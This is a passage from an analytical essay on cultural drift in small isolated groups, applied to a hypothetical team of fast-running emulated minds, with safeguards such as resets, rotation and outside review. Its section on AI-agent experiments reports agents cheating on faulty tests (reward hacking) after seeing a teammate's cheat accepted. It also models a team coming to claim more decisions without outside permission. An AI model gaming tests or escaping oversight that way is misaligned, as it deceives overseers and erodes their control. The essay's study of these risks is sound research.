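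These numbers aren't directly comparable with the table because they compare two populations at a time, and when only one has drifted, the result is roughly a quarter of the model's F. On that basis, a team of ten with 10 percent contact would differ from its parent population by about 0.08, or as much as Germans differ from Americans. At 41 percent contact, it would differ about as much as one American region does from another. A team sealed long enough to lose all its variety would have a score of about 0.33, well above Egypt's.

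This applies only to traits that people copy at random, and few survey questions about religion or family measure such traits. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, also warn that no value of F_ST is large or small in itself. An F_ST of 0.1 in how people greet each other might not matter, while the same difference in views on when to use force could be dangerous.

The measured differences also suggest that the island model leaves out something important. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) asked 759 herders in northern Kenya about 49 norms. Clans and territorial sections within an ethnic group differed by 0.002 to 0.058, while the four ethnic groups differed from each other by 0.087 to 0.215. The smallest, the Rendille, has about 60,000 people. For drift to keep a group that size even 0.087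 apart from the others, only about five of its members could copy an outsider in each round. These groups compete for the same pastures and wells, so they must have far more contact than that.

In Switzerland, people on either side of the boundary between French and German speakers are nearly identical genetically, yet *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* reports that cultural differences have also persisted there despite ongoing contact. Some of these differences may reflect different circumstances or laws. But the model also assumes that people copy everyone they meet equally readily, which they don't.

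### Why contact can fail

One reason is conformity, the tendency to adopt the majority's habit more often than its share of the group would predict. Suppose each of our colleagues looks at three people and does what at least two of them do. One in ten of the people they see is an outsider, and all the outsiders do something that nobody on the team does. A member sees two or more outsiders only 2.8 percent of the time, so most of the contact has no effect. In a large group, the outside habit would stall at about 7 percent of members, whereas under random copying it would eventually spread to everyone.

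Conformity can also help an outside habit take over. In this example, the habit spreads to everyone if it reaches about 26 percent of members, or if contact rises above 11 percent. In a team of ten, three people might adopt it by chance within a few dozen rounds, and the rest would probably follow. Conformity therefore makes the effect of contact closer to all-or-nothing, and a small team is less able than a large one to stay just below the threshold.

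Mesoudi argues that migrants can preserve a group's culture by adopting it, and that surprisingly little conformity is enough to maintain realistic differences between groups. But people who migrate as adults rarely adopt all their new country's values. In one study of migrant families in the United States, 13 of 26 attitudes had moved at least halfway towards American values between the first and second generations, and 23 had done so by the fourth. Attitudes to trust changed more than family and moral values. An adult recruit could therefore remain a source of outside values for years, especially on moral questions.

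Distrust also weakens contact. In Axelrod's (1997) model from *The Dissemination of Culture*, people are more likely to copy a neighbour who already resembles them. Neighbours with nothing in common don't influence each other at all, so separate cultures can survive side by side even though people who interact become more alike.

The same effect could remove the balance between push and contact. Suppose outsiders' influence starts at 10 percent and falls steadily with distance, reaching zero when the team is 50 points away. A push of 1 point per round then takes the team to about 12 points instead of 9. If influence reaches zero at 30 points, the pull weakens before it can match the push, so the team never settles and keeps moving away. A team could therefore look stable for many rounds and then break away because its members had become slightly quicker to dismiss outsiders.

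The Kenyan data give this some support. Handley and Mathew found that an increase in cultural F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the probability that someone would endorse cooperating with a stranger from the other group. People who refuse to help a stranger may still learn from one, though. The Rendille were also more willing to cooperate with the Samburu, a stronger neighbouring people, than with another Rendille clan, so people can put need ahead of similarity.

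*Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (Flache and Macy, 2011) notes that Axelrod's separate cultures collapse if people occasionally change a trait at random. Two neighbours who had nothing in common may then happen to share something and start copying each other again. Differences last much longer if people respond to several neighbours at once, because a lone innovator gets outvoted. The paper concludes that a group's ability to discourage experiments may be what sustains diversity. By that account, a team that punishes odd behaviour is harder for outsiders to influence, even if it meets them often.

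Broadcasts and newsletters reach everybody, but they are a poor substitute for conversation. A newsletter from headquarters might show the whole staff at lunch together and leave out the three in ten who eat at their desks. The team would then copy a tidier version of the firm than the real one. A newsletter is also one-way, so its writers can't learn from it that readers have started using "approved" in a new sense. In some simulations that add mass media to Axelrod's model, weak messages make a population more uniform, while strong ones can preserve differences. One possible reason is that a strong message quickly wins over receptive people, who then have less in common with everyone else.

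Members may also choose which outsiders they talk to. If those outsiders are themselves c points away from the parent population's average, the team settles at

d = c + b(1 − m)/m

Suppose the eight colleagues in the other building keep in touch only with old friends at headquarters who are 6 points more hostile to management than the rest of the staff. With a push of 1 point and 10 percent contact, they end up 15 points away from the rest of the staff. Raising contact to 41 percent reduces the gap to about 7 points, but more contact with the same friends can't bring it below 6. A team that already talks to outsiders a lot would therefore reduce the gap more by choosing those outsiders at random than by increasing contact.

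### The benefits of partial isolation

Enough contact to prevent divergence may also prevent a group from finding new ideas. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) gave groups of six people 72 attempts each to improve a virtual remedy by combining ingredients. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, and the best remedies needed advanced ingredients from both. In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each attempt. Each of the other groups worked as three pairs, and from the 36th attempt members occasionally visited another pair.

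The fully connected groups did better at first. They copied whoever was ahead, went down one path together, and found their best remedy after 35 attempts on average. But none of the 12 reached the advanced ingredients on both paths, while seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven combined them. In three of the five that failed, the pairs all happened to take the same path, so the visitors had nothing new to share.

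The timing of contact therefore matters as well as the amount. The pairs benefited because they had time to diverge before they met. If visits had begun at the first attempt, the pairs might well have converged as early as the fully connected groups did. Derex and Boyd also point out that their players could learn an ingredient just by seeing it. Where skills are hard to copy, small isolated groups would lose more of them, so an intermediate level of contact is probably best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, likewise argue that intermediate fragmentation is best for accumulating culture.

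It is less clear that partial isolation would improve a group's values. Each player in the experiment received a score, so when two pairs met they could tell whose remedy was better. If two teams spent a year apart and came to disagree about whether juniors should contradict their seniors, they would have no score to settle it, and might adopt the view of the larger or more confident team.

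## What sets the speed of cultural drift?

The formulas for drift and contact give change per copying round, and a round has no fixed length. In human groups it is hard to tell which unit of time to use, because years, conversations, decisions and births all accumulate together. In an emulated team running at 1,000 times human speed, they would accumulate at different rates. In thirty calendar days the team would live through 82 subjective years and might hold 82 years' worth of meetings, but it would raise no children and hear only a month of news.

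### Six possible clocks

The table shows what a sealed team of ten would accumulate in those thirty days.

| What might drive change | Amount in thirty calendar days | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 30 days | What an office team changes in a month |
| Conversations | 120,000 hours per person, at four hours per subjective day | 82 years' worth |
| Decisions | About 4,300 at one per subjective week, or 30 if each must wait a calendar day for outsiders | 82 years' worth, or about seven months' worth |
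| Turnover | None, or eight complete replacements if members serve ten subjective years each | None, or eight replacements' worth |
| Child learners | None, where a human community would raise about three generations | None |
| Outside events | 30 days of news | A month's worth |

Calendar time is the weakest candidate, because the speed of drift varies too much for elapsed time to be useful for prediction. Pairs of students agreed on names for abstract figures within minutes, and laboratory groups built traditions over 12-minute generations. Most kibbutzim shared income equally for about half a century, then gave it up within about fifteen years.

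Conversation explains changes in speech and in loosely held judgements, such as how far a light seems to move, much better than it explains changes in settled attitudes. In *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey analysed answers to 183 questions that an American survey had asked the same people three times between 2006 and 2014. If people update their views, their third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If they have settled views but answer a little differently each day, the first two answers should predict the third about equally well. The results were mixed but fitted settled views somewhat better, even though everyone must have had thousands of conversations between interviews.

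Those people mostly kept talking to the same sort of people as before, so perhaps nothing pushed them to change. The students at Bennington did change after moving into a community with different politics. The amount of conversation probably matters less than whether it exposes people to something new, and a sealed team would run short of new ideas.

People can also stop adapting their language while they keep talking. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, describes two online communities of beer reviewers whose members first picked up the group's language and later stopped following its changes. Members who stayed longer took longer to reach that point. So a member's first year of conversation may change her speech more than her tenth.

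The effect of decisions on drift is harder to assess, because researchers seem not to have measured cultural change against the number of decisions a group makes. The kind of decision also matters, since crimes in Aum Shinrikyo led to further crimes in a way that a thousand decisions about yoga classes wouldn't have. A team of fast-running emulated minds could set precedents very quickly, but only on matters it can settle without waiting for outsiders.

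Turnover mattered in the light experiments, where a planted exaggeration faded each time a member was replaced. But many adults changed their norms without being replaced, including kibbutz members and the residents of Synanon. A team with no turnover would lack both a source of change and the correction that recruits bring, so we can't assume it would be more stable.

Outside events, such as the kibbutz debts and the missionary's visit to Pitcairn, explain many of the abrupt changes in real communities. They can also cause small changes. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) studied an online community that promoted eating disorders, whose members began misspelling their hashtags to get around a ban on the originals. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer-running surveys that adults' attitudes and values change after major life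 transitions.

A fast team would encounter few events like marriage or emigration in a month of news. But waking up as a computer program would be a bigger transition than either, and every member would go through it on the first day. Much of an emulated team's change might therefore come at the start and have little to do with drift.

### Which changes need newcomers

| Change | Time it took | Did it need newcomers or children? |
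|---|---|---|
| Private names for figures | Minutes | No |
| Barely measurable shift in a vowel | Months | No |
| House rules and unspoken debts at a polar station | One winter | No, though earlier crews supplied many of them |
| Liberal politics at Bennington | A few years | No, but teachers already held these views |
| From first serious violence to the worst known act in closed groups | Weeks to six years | No, though departures may have helped |
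| Grammar of Nicaraguan Sign Language | Little more than a decade | Yes, young children |
| New Zealand English | About fifty years | Yes, two generations of children |

Full dialects and new grammars seem to need children, so a team of adults probably wouldn't develop either, even in 82 years.

Institutions also seem to need newcomers to become settled, because people who arrive to find a rule in place may treat it as a fact of life, as Lynne Zucker argued. In a team that never recruits, everyone was there when the rule began, so everyone knows they could have chosen differently. That should make both good and bad rules easier to undo. However, people forget a lot in 82 years, and no human group has kept the same adults long enough to show whether they would come to treat their own rules as facts of life.

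The pace also depends on the kind of trait. Currie and Mace (2014), in *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates*, compared societies in sub-Saharan Africa with those in island Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Features of social organisation that changed quickly in one region tended to change quickly in the other, despite the regions' separate histories. A single rate of cultural change would therefore be misleading even if we knew which measure of time to use.

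### Why a six-month rate can't be multiplied

Suppose a study finds that an isolated crew's average answer has moved one point on a 100-point scale in six months. At a constant rate, it would move 164 points in 82 years, which is more than the scale allows.

Real cultural changes slow down when researchers measure them over longer periods. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of objects that archaeologists had dated, such as arrowheads, clay pipes and longhouses. He measured change as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the later and earlier sizes, and divided it by the time between them. The typical rate fell as the interval T grew:

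rate ∝ T^(−0.6)

so that

total change = rate × T ∝ T^0.4

A typical dimension changed by about 2.2 percent over one year and by about 42 percent over a thousand years, which is only 16 times as much on the logarithmic scale.

Perreault's relation gives a typical change of about 1.7 percent over six months and about 14 percent over 82 years. If builders started with 20-metre longhouses and made each new one longer, that typical 82-year change would bring the length to about 22.7 metres. Growth of 1.7 percent every six months would instead produce houses over 300 metres long. On the logarithmic scale, compounding the six-month rate overstates the change by a factor of 164^0.6, or about 21.

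The main reason is that changes reverse. Builders lengthen houses for a while and then shorten them, and a comparison of the first house with the last misses everything in between. If each half-year's change were equally likely to go either way, the typical distance from the start would grow with the square root of the number of steps. Function also sets limits, since nobody can use an arrowhead the size of a spade. This gives several possible answers for the crew that moved one point in six months:

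| Assumption | Points moved after 82 years |
|---|---|
| Same direction every time | 164, so it would reach the end of the scale |
| Each step equally likely to go either way | About 13 |
| Perreault's relation | About 8 |

The three main views of small groups therefore lead to different extrapolations. Chance drift should slow in this way, but a leader who keeps pushing in one direction could produce change closer to the top row. We would need evidence that the change was continuing in the same direction before extrapolating from a short study.

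Measurement error could produce a similar pattern. If a questionnaire is off by 0.2 points on average, whatever the interval, a crew that never changed would appear to move at 0.4 points a year over six months but only 0.02 points a year over ten years. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that this explains most of the same pattern in biology. They randomly shuffled the amounts of change in each dataset among the time intervals and recalculated the rates. In their largest dataset, a model fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6 percent of the variation in the real rates, compared with 86.9 percent for a model fitted to the real data.

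They didn't analyse cultural data. Pure measurement error would make rates fall in proportion to 1/T, where T is the interval over which change is measured. That is a steeper fall than Perreault found, but a mixture of error and real change could produce his slope. If the short-term changes are real, people keep trying new habits and dropping them, whereas if they are error, hardly anything happened. Neither explanation justifies estimating long-term change by multiplying a short-term rate by a longer period.

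Perreault also doubts that his results necessarily extend to social norms. Archaeologists may also miss the fastest changes, because a village that suddenly makes different pots looks like one with new inhabitants. I trust the general warning more than the exponent of 0.4, which describes objects rather than norms.

*Game-Changing Innovations*, which models how cultures can change gradually or in bursts, warns that a patchy record can make gradual change look sudden. Someone who checked on a fast team once a calendar day would see it at intervals of 2.7 subjective years, so even a slow shift might look like a series of jumps.

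### Modern culture and the choice of unit

*The Pace of Modern Culture* (2020), by Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues, found that culture and animals changed at broadly similar rates, although people often assume that modern culture changes unusually fast. According to Inside Science, the paper covered American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, novels from 1840 to 1890, British Medical Journal articles from 1960 to 2008 and cars on sale in the United States from 1950 to 2010. It compared these with animals such as Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth. According to Scientific American, biologists had chosen to study those animals because they hoped to see evolution happen within decades.

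Perreault objected that the comparison animals have generations of about a year. Culture changes about as fast per year as fast-evolving moths do, but much faster per generation, taking a human generation as about 20 years. The unit also matters for a team of fast-running emulated minds, which would change enormously per calendar month but perhaps quite slowly per subjective year, and which has no generations to count.

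### What emulation would change

Emulated minds would have no births or deaths unless somebody arranged them. Ageing would also be a choice, and its effect on values is unclear. If adults become set in their ways because their brains age, keeping an emulation's brain at 30 might also keep its values easy to change. If they settle because they accumulate experience and commitments, the emulation would settle anyway. The beer reviewers give some support to the second explanation, since they stopped adapting at different points according to how long they would stay in the community, but people change their vocabulary far more readily than their morals.

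Copying minds would allow new kinds of turnover. If headquarters saved a copy of each member on the first day, it could later bring one back, with the founding values intact, to rejoin the team. That copy would pull the team back towards its original norms, as newcomers did in the light experiments, until the others won them over. Copying could also produce a team of ten from one person. Such a team would have almost no initial variety for random copying to remove, so the early burst of drift would largely disappear. However, it would start with that one person's peculiarities, the most extreme founder effect possible.

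A faithful emulation would presumably still need sleep. At 1,000 times human speed, eight hours of sleep would take about 29 calendar seconds, so sleep wouldn't change the comparison with 82 human years unless engineers removed the need for it.

Boredom could matter more. To the team, the outside world would seem almost still. A daily newspaper would arrive every 2.7 subjective years, and a live 90-minute football match would last two months. The members wouldn't run out of old material, since one who read a book a day would need only 30,000 books. But they would have very little news to discuss, and they would have heard each other's stories many times.

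In Antarctica, people in that position withdrew from each other. Suppose an emulated team talks for four hours a day in its first ten years and 24 minutes a day in the remaining 72. Over those 82 years, it would have about as much conversation as a team that always talked for four hours a day would have in 17. But boredom could also speed up change by making people try new habits just because they are new.

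### Evidence from groups of AI agents

Groups of AI agents give some evidence about minds that don't run on human time. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five games. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round and then kept it indefinitely.

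Faster hardware would have let the group agree in less time, but not in fewer rounds. This supports the view that drift in arbitrary conventions depends on the number of conversations rather than on elapsed time. It also shows a limit, because further conversation changed nothing after the group had agreed, and more rounds would not have increased divergence.

Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move, so the choice of letter wasn't purely luck. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, found that luck matters less in larger groups. With eight agents, either of two names could win, but with 800, a slight bias made the same name win consistently. The number of rounds a group needed to agree grew roughly in proportion to its size, as in the random-copying model. Ashery and colleagues instead found similar speeds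 in groups of up to 200, probably because their agents earned points for matching and almost always switched after a failure.

A fast team's archive might affect its culture more than the number of hours its members spend talking. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network with over two million registered AI agents. The agents posted and commented constantly but hardly adapted to each other, and no lasting leaders emerged. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared memory. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of only three agents a shared store of text that gradually decayed, and these groups developed roles, procedures and myths.

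*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days. The towns had the same rules but used different language models, and they diverged within a week. One had no recorded crimes, while in another all ten agents were dead within four days. Repeated runs with the same model had broadly similar outcomes, so the rapid divergence came mostly from which model the founders used, not from random drift.

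The best evidence on decisions comes from experiments on cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment with three models, one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating by 41 to 77 percentage points, and two more raised it by only another 4 to 10. The rate of cheating differed greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

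The effect depended on memory. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. If emulations behaved like this, restarting them regularly from saved copies would remove much of what a team had learned to tolerate, but also most of its experience.

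But emulated people would differ from these agents in ways that affect this result. The agents' underlying networks stayed fixed, so an agent's behavior changed only while the evidence remained in the text it was reading. A person's brain changes with experience, so removing the evidence wouldn't undo the effects of a year of cheating. The agents also had no friendships to protect, no need for rest and no past beyond their training. And a group made from one model is more like several copies of one person than a group of colleagues.

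Training may also make language models unusually ready to go along with a group, because developers train them to produce answers that people like. Some critics think the naming-game results may reflect what the models had already read about such games, but Ashery's team disputes this in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). And agents that choose the same letter don't necessarily share a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a norm also requires shared expectations, which matching behaviour can't establish. These experiments can therefore help to identify what sets the speed of drift in labels and simple precedents, but they provide little evidence about how long a person would take to give up a value.

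## How far might a small team of fast emulated minds diverge?

Suppose a laboratory emulates ten people who have agreed to work on an urgent research problem, runs them at 1,000 times human speed, and collects their results after thirty calendar days. By then the team has lived together for about 82 subjective years. Nobody can forecast how far their norms and values would have moved, but simple arithmetic can show which assumptions the answer depends on.

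### Where the human evidence runs out

The team experiences as much time as Mars-500's 520 days in about 12.5 hours. The half-century during which most kibbutzim shared income equally would take 18 days, and Pitcairn's history since 1790 would take about 86 days. Pitcairn is a poor comparison because children and grandchildren took over from the founders in its first 82 years. No group of adults has spent decades in isolation without gaining or losing a member.

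Researchers have followed adults in ordinary life for longer. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found in two German panels that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, only a handful of studies have tracked adults' values over time, and the longest it mentions covered 18 and 26 years. The team would live through 26 years in nine and a half days, so this evidence covers less than a third of its month.

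The team would also lack many of the usual causes of change. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three causes of value change in adults that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz has suggested: events such as wars and economic crises, physical decline with age, and milestones such as marriage or retirement. The team hears only a month of news, need not age, and may have few milestones. If these are the main causes, the team's basic values might change less in 82 years than an ordinary person's would.

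### Half an hour that lasts three weeks

If a team member running at full speed talks to an ordinary person for half an hour, the conversation lasts about 21 subjective days. At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, she hears one word roughly every seven subjective minutes. She would have to do other work between words, so the conversation would be more like exchanging letters.

She could slow down to human speed instead. But if she does so alone, the other nine live through three weeks without her, and if all ten slow down, work on the project stops. Suppose they all slow down for one hour each calendar day. Over the month, each member talks with outsiders for 30 hours and with colleagues for about 120,000 hours, assuming four hours per subjective day, so outsiders account for 0.025 percent of the conversation. Raising their share to 10 percent would take about 13,300 hours of conversation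 with outsiders, or 556 calendar days of non-stop talk, and the thirty-day project would last more than nineteen months.

Hanson expects emulations to cluster at a few standard speeds, and suggests that they might visit the cultures of other speeds as exotic holiday destinations. The team could have more contact with people who run at its own speed. For example, the laboratory could start new copies of colleagues from files it saved on the first day. Those copies would represent the outside world well, since the outside world would have aged by at most a month. Old letters and recordings would stay accurate for the same reason, though the team couldn't get answers to new questions from them.

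### Three illustrative cases

The cases below are illustrations, because nobody has measured the pushes they assume. One copying round is a year's worth of conversation and decisions at an ordinary human pace. The contact rate m includes copying from new copies and recordings of outsiders, and the push b is in points per round on a 100-point scale. After t rounds, the team has moved

shift = b × (1 − m)/m × [1 − (1 − m)^t]

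or simply b × t if there is no contact.

In the middle case, the push is 0.5 points per round for working norms and for trust in outsiders, and 0.1 for basic values. The push is half as strong in the low case and twice as strong in the high case. Slang and house customs have no push, but each member has a 2 percent chance per round of inventing a replacement for any given custom.

| | Low | Middle | High |
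|---|---|---|---|
| Clock: years' worth of talk and decisions | 17, because bored members talk less | 82 | 164, because they talk twice as much |
| Contact rate | 10% | 1% | None |
| Push | Half | As stated above | Double |
| Slang and customs the team invented itself | 13% | 61% | 96% |
| Shift in working norms | 2 points | 28 points | To the end of the scale |
| Loss of trust in outsiders | 2 points | 33 points | To the end of the scale |
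| Shift in basic values | 0.4 points | 6 points | 33 points |

In the middle case, the team would sound odd to its former colleagues. Its members would probably keep most of their accents and grammar, as adults usually do, but more than half of their slang and house customs would be unique to the team. These differences would matter little unless the team had also changed the meaning of a word like "approved".

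For working norms, suppose the scale measures how large a decision the team thinks it may make without asking anyone outside, where 0 means no decision and 100 means any decision. If the laboratory's answer is 20, the team's answer in the middle case is 48. The team could plausibly be pushed in this direction, because a calendar day spent waiting for permission is 2.7 years for the team.

Trust has the same push but falls further, because people learn less from outsiders they distrust. The calculation assumes that outsiders' influence weakens steadily as trust falls and disappears after a 50-point drop. With a push of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the team would reach that point after about 70 subjective years, or on the 26th day, and nothing outsiders said after that would restore its trust.

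The figures for basic values are the least certain. The push is small because adults' values seem fairly stable, and because most of the changes in astronauts' answers reversed around the time they came home. But none of those people had been away for decades. If basic values moved as easily as working norms, the middle case would be 28 points instead of 6. The high case requires a push in the same direction for all 82 years, such as from a dominant leader. Only a small minority of new religious groups are known to have escalated to killing.

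### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the middle case for working norms.

| Change to the middle case | Shift in working norms |
|---|---|
| No change | 28 points |
| 17 years' worth of talk and decisions | 8 |
| 164 years' worth | 40 |
| 10% contact | 4.5 |
| No contact | 41 |
| Half the push | 14 |
| Double the push | 56 |
| Push equally likely to go either way each year | About 3 |
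| 100 times human speed instead of 1,000 | 4 |

The most important assumption is that the push keeps its direction. If it is equally likely to go either way each year, the team typically ends up only about 3 points from where it started, the smallest shift in the table. So a forecaster should first ask whether anything about the team's situation would keep pushing it the same way. The long wait for permission would, and a forceful leader might, but a run of small accidents wouldn't.

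Contact makes almost as much difference, and the laboratory can control it. Running the team at 100 times human speed would also reduce drift a great deal, but the team would do only 8.2 subjective years of work in the month.

### Ten copies of one person

The laboratory might prefer to copy its best researcher ten times. The copies would work well together at first, but they would not provide ten independent opinions. If the errors in ten people's judgements have a correlation of r, averaging the judgements is as useful as averaging

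10 / (1 + 9r)

independent ones. For ordinary colleagues with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 5.3. For copies with a correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.2. These correlations are guesses, but copies would surely start near the top of the range, because they have the same memories and the same blind spots. If the original tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, all ten will probably overlook it, and a unanimous vote will mean little.

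The copies would become more independent as their experiences differed, but those experiences could also change their values. The laboratory therefore can't count on getting ten independent opinions from people whose values haven't changed. The copies could also come into conflict, with each pursuing its own happiness. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, points out that people partly want things for themselves.

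### What writers on emulation have proposed

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed replacing each copy after a short period of work, before its values had time to change, with a fresh one from the same saved state. For a job that takes longer to learn, the laboratory would save a new version once the emulation had learned what it needed and copy that version for each part of the work. Resets preserve whatever values the saved copy has. Shulman thought groups of such copies could enforce treaties or protect a liberal constitution, but could also staff a permanent totalitarian state.

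Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Hanson 2011) that this arrangement could greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt to their different tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single version good at the average task may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also doubted that values can easily be separated from the rest of a mind, so finding and removing changes in them might take a lot of resources. His objection seems strongest for long research projects, where much of what a researcher learns is hard to write down.

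The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes between thinking that solves a specific problem and thinking that may change the thinker's values. He would be fairly comfortable asking ten copies of himself to spend a subjective week each on ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample, but much less comfortable doing whatever a copy decided after ten thousand years of thought about morality. He also says that everyone would see the flaws in a plan to lock researchers in a house without internet for ten years, yet people accept similar plans when the house is a simulation.

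Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked whether the copies could spend their first few years working out how to prevent drift. Armstrong expected to fail if he had only the resources inside the simulation. His caution seems right for a team of ten, because the people designing the protection would also be the ones who needed it. However, another participant pointed out that if nobody is allowed to think for long, somebody has to decide with less thought.

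*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is more optimistic. It argues that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and that competent plans can avoid running one 10,000 times faster than everything else until it goes insane. But it also predicts that an emulation will drift from its original unless somebody takes countermeasures. The emulation would have to keep studying its original just to keep understanding her goals. This would be hard at 1,000 times human speed, because the emulation would see only one new day of her behaviour every 2.7 subjective years.

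One commenter expected a faster copy to diverge rapidly, find conversations more boring and become more skilled at them. The post's author replied that values become much more stable after childhood, but the commenter could still imagine a version of himself, after hundreds of years, that he would find horrifying. The two claims are compatible, because slow changes can add up over centuries. Neither person had evidence about how much a copy would change in 82 years.

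In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson sees no reason to expect digital minds to drift faster relative to their own pace of life. He thinks people should accept changes in their values that are roughly what biological humans would have made anyway, even if they come sooner. This position is reasonable for a whole society of emulations, but it is harder to apply to ten of them doing a month's work for someone else, because the people who commissioned the work still hold the values they had when it began.

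### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resets from saved copies | Change that builds up in members' minds | Lost learning, and deletion of people |
| Short, narrow tasks | Long reflection that changes values | Large problems may not divide into small ones |
| Slow periods with outsiders | Mistrust and forgotten outside norms | Calendar time |
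| Rotation of members | A steady shift away from the founding norms | Lost experience, and newcomers may conform |
| Parallel teams | Reliance on one team's accidents | More computing, and a shared bias remains |
| Outside review | Harmful action by a team that has changed | Long waits, and too much work to check |

Resets limit how long a push can act. In the middle case, resetting everyone once a decade would keep the shift in working norms below about 5 points. But the team's archive would survive each reset, so a new copy could pick up a bad precedent from old meeting minutes. The laboratory would therefore need to decide what the copies may read, as well as how long each one runs before a reset.

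Short tasks are the simplest protection against drift when the work suits them. A subjective week takes about ten calendar minutes, and a stranger can check a mathematical proof without trusting its author. But for a large research problem, somebody must choose the tasks and fit the answers together. That person would accumulate decades of experience even if everyone else worked for only a week each.

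Slow periods need not use much computing. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that halving an emulation's speed roughly halves its cost, until it runs so slowly that memory becomes the main expense. But slow periods take up calendar time, which may be unacceptable if the team exists because its work is urgent.

Rotating members limits drift without slowing the team down. Suppose the laboratory replaces one of the ten each subjective year with a copy from the first day. In the middle case, working norms shift by only about 4 points if newcomers keep their original norms. The shift reaches 8 points if newcomers move halfway to the team's position as soon as they arrive, and 15 if they move 80 percent of the way. In experiments where groups judged a light, newcomers moved somewhere between 50 and 80 percent of the way, though people are likely to resist more on matters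 they care about. The laboratory could bring in newcomers two or three at a time so that they could support each other.

Running several teams in parallel would show how much of the change is random. If nine teams start from the same files and each drifts about 3 points in a random direction, their average will typically be only 1 point from the start. But if a shared pressure moves every team 28 points in the same direction, the average moves 28 points too, so agreement among the teams doesn't show that they have stayed near their starting point. Using different people in each team would be a better check than running the same ten again.

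Outside review can stop a changed team from acting, though it can't stop the team from changing. The amount of work makes review difficult. Ten people who work eight hours per subjective day produce 2.4 million hours of work in the month, while one reviewer working at ordinary human speed has about 240 hours to check it. Even a hundred reviewers would have only one hour for every hundred hours of the team's work.

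*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that copies with less experience could supervise those with more. One test is to give an early copy a short, accurate summary of what the team now wants to do. If the early copy is confident that the plan breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the team has probably drifted. A second test is to give several early copies the same evidence in different orders and see whether they reach different conclusions. The supervisors may also change as they learn what the team knows, so the laboratory would have to replace them too.

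For a long project, the best compromise seems to be combining rotation with outside approval for any irreversible action. Rotation slows a steady shift, and approval limits the damage if rotation fails. Waiting for approval of every decision would defeat the purpose of running fast, but a team could probably wait for a few.

### The objection to deleting copies

If the laboratory resets all ten members every subjective day, it deletes 300,000 copies in thirty calendar days. Each copy would have the memories and feelings of an adult human, plus a day of memories that nobody else has. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* treats it as a fairly uncontroversial assumption that digital minds could have moral status at least equal to that of humans. If these copies have that status, one might see the resets as mass killing.

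Shulman argues that some people would willingly accept deletion. Many who have thought about survival agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters is psychological connection, which a nearly identical copy would preserve. Someone with this view might see losing a day as no worse than forgetting the night before. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Hanson likewise expects emulations to regard ending a short-lived copy as choosing not to remember something. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says that most copies would last only a few hours before they ended or retired.

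This answer is more convincing when a copy has run for an hour than when it has run for ten years. A copy that has lived for a decade has friendships and unfinished work that the saved version knows nothing about. The person who consented on the first day may no longer speak for the copy that faces deletion. If the copy has come to reject the arrangement, the laboratory must either override its wishes or give up the reset, and it may face this choice most often when the copy's values have changed the most.

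The laboratory could retire old copies instead of deleting them. Running 300,000 retirees at human speed would take about 30 times as much computing as the fast team itself. Running them at a thousandth of human speed would take only 3 percent as much computing as the team, but each retiree would experience less than 45 minutes during the month. Rotation needs only 82 retirements, so running all of those retirees at human speed would take little extra computing.

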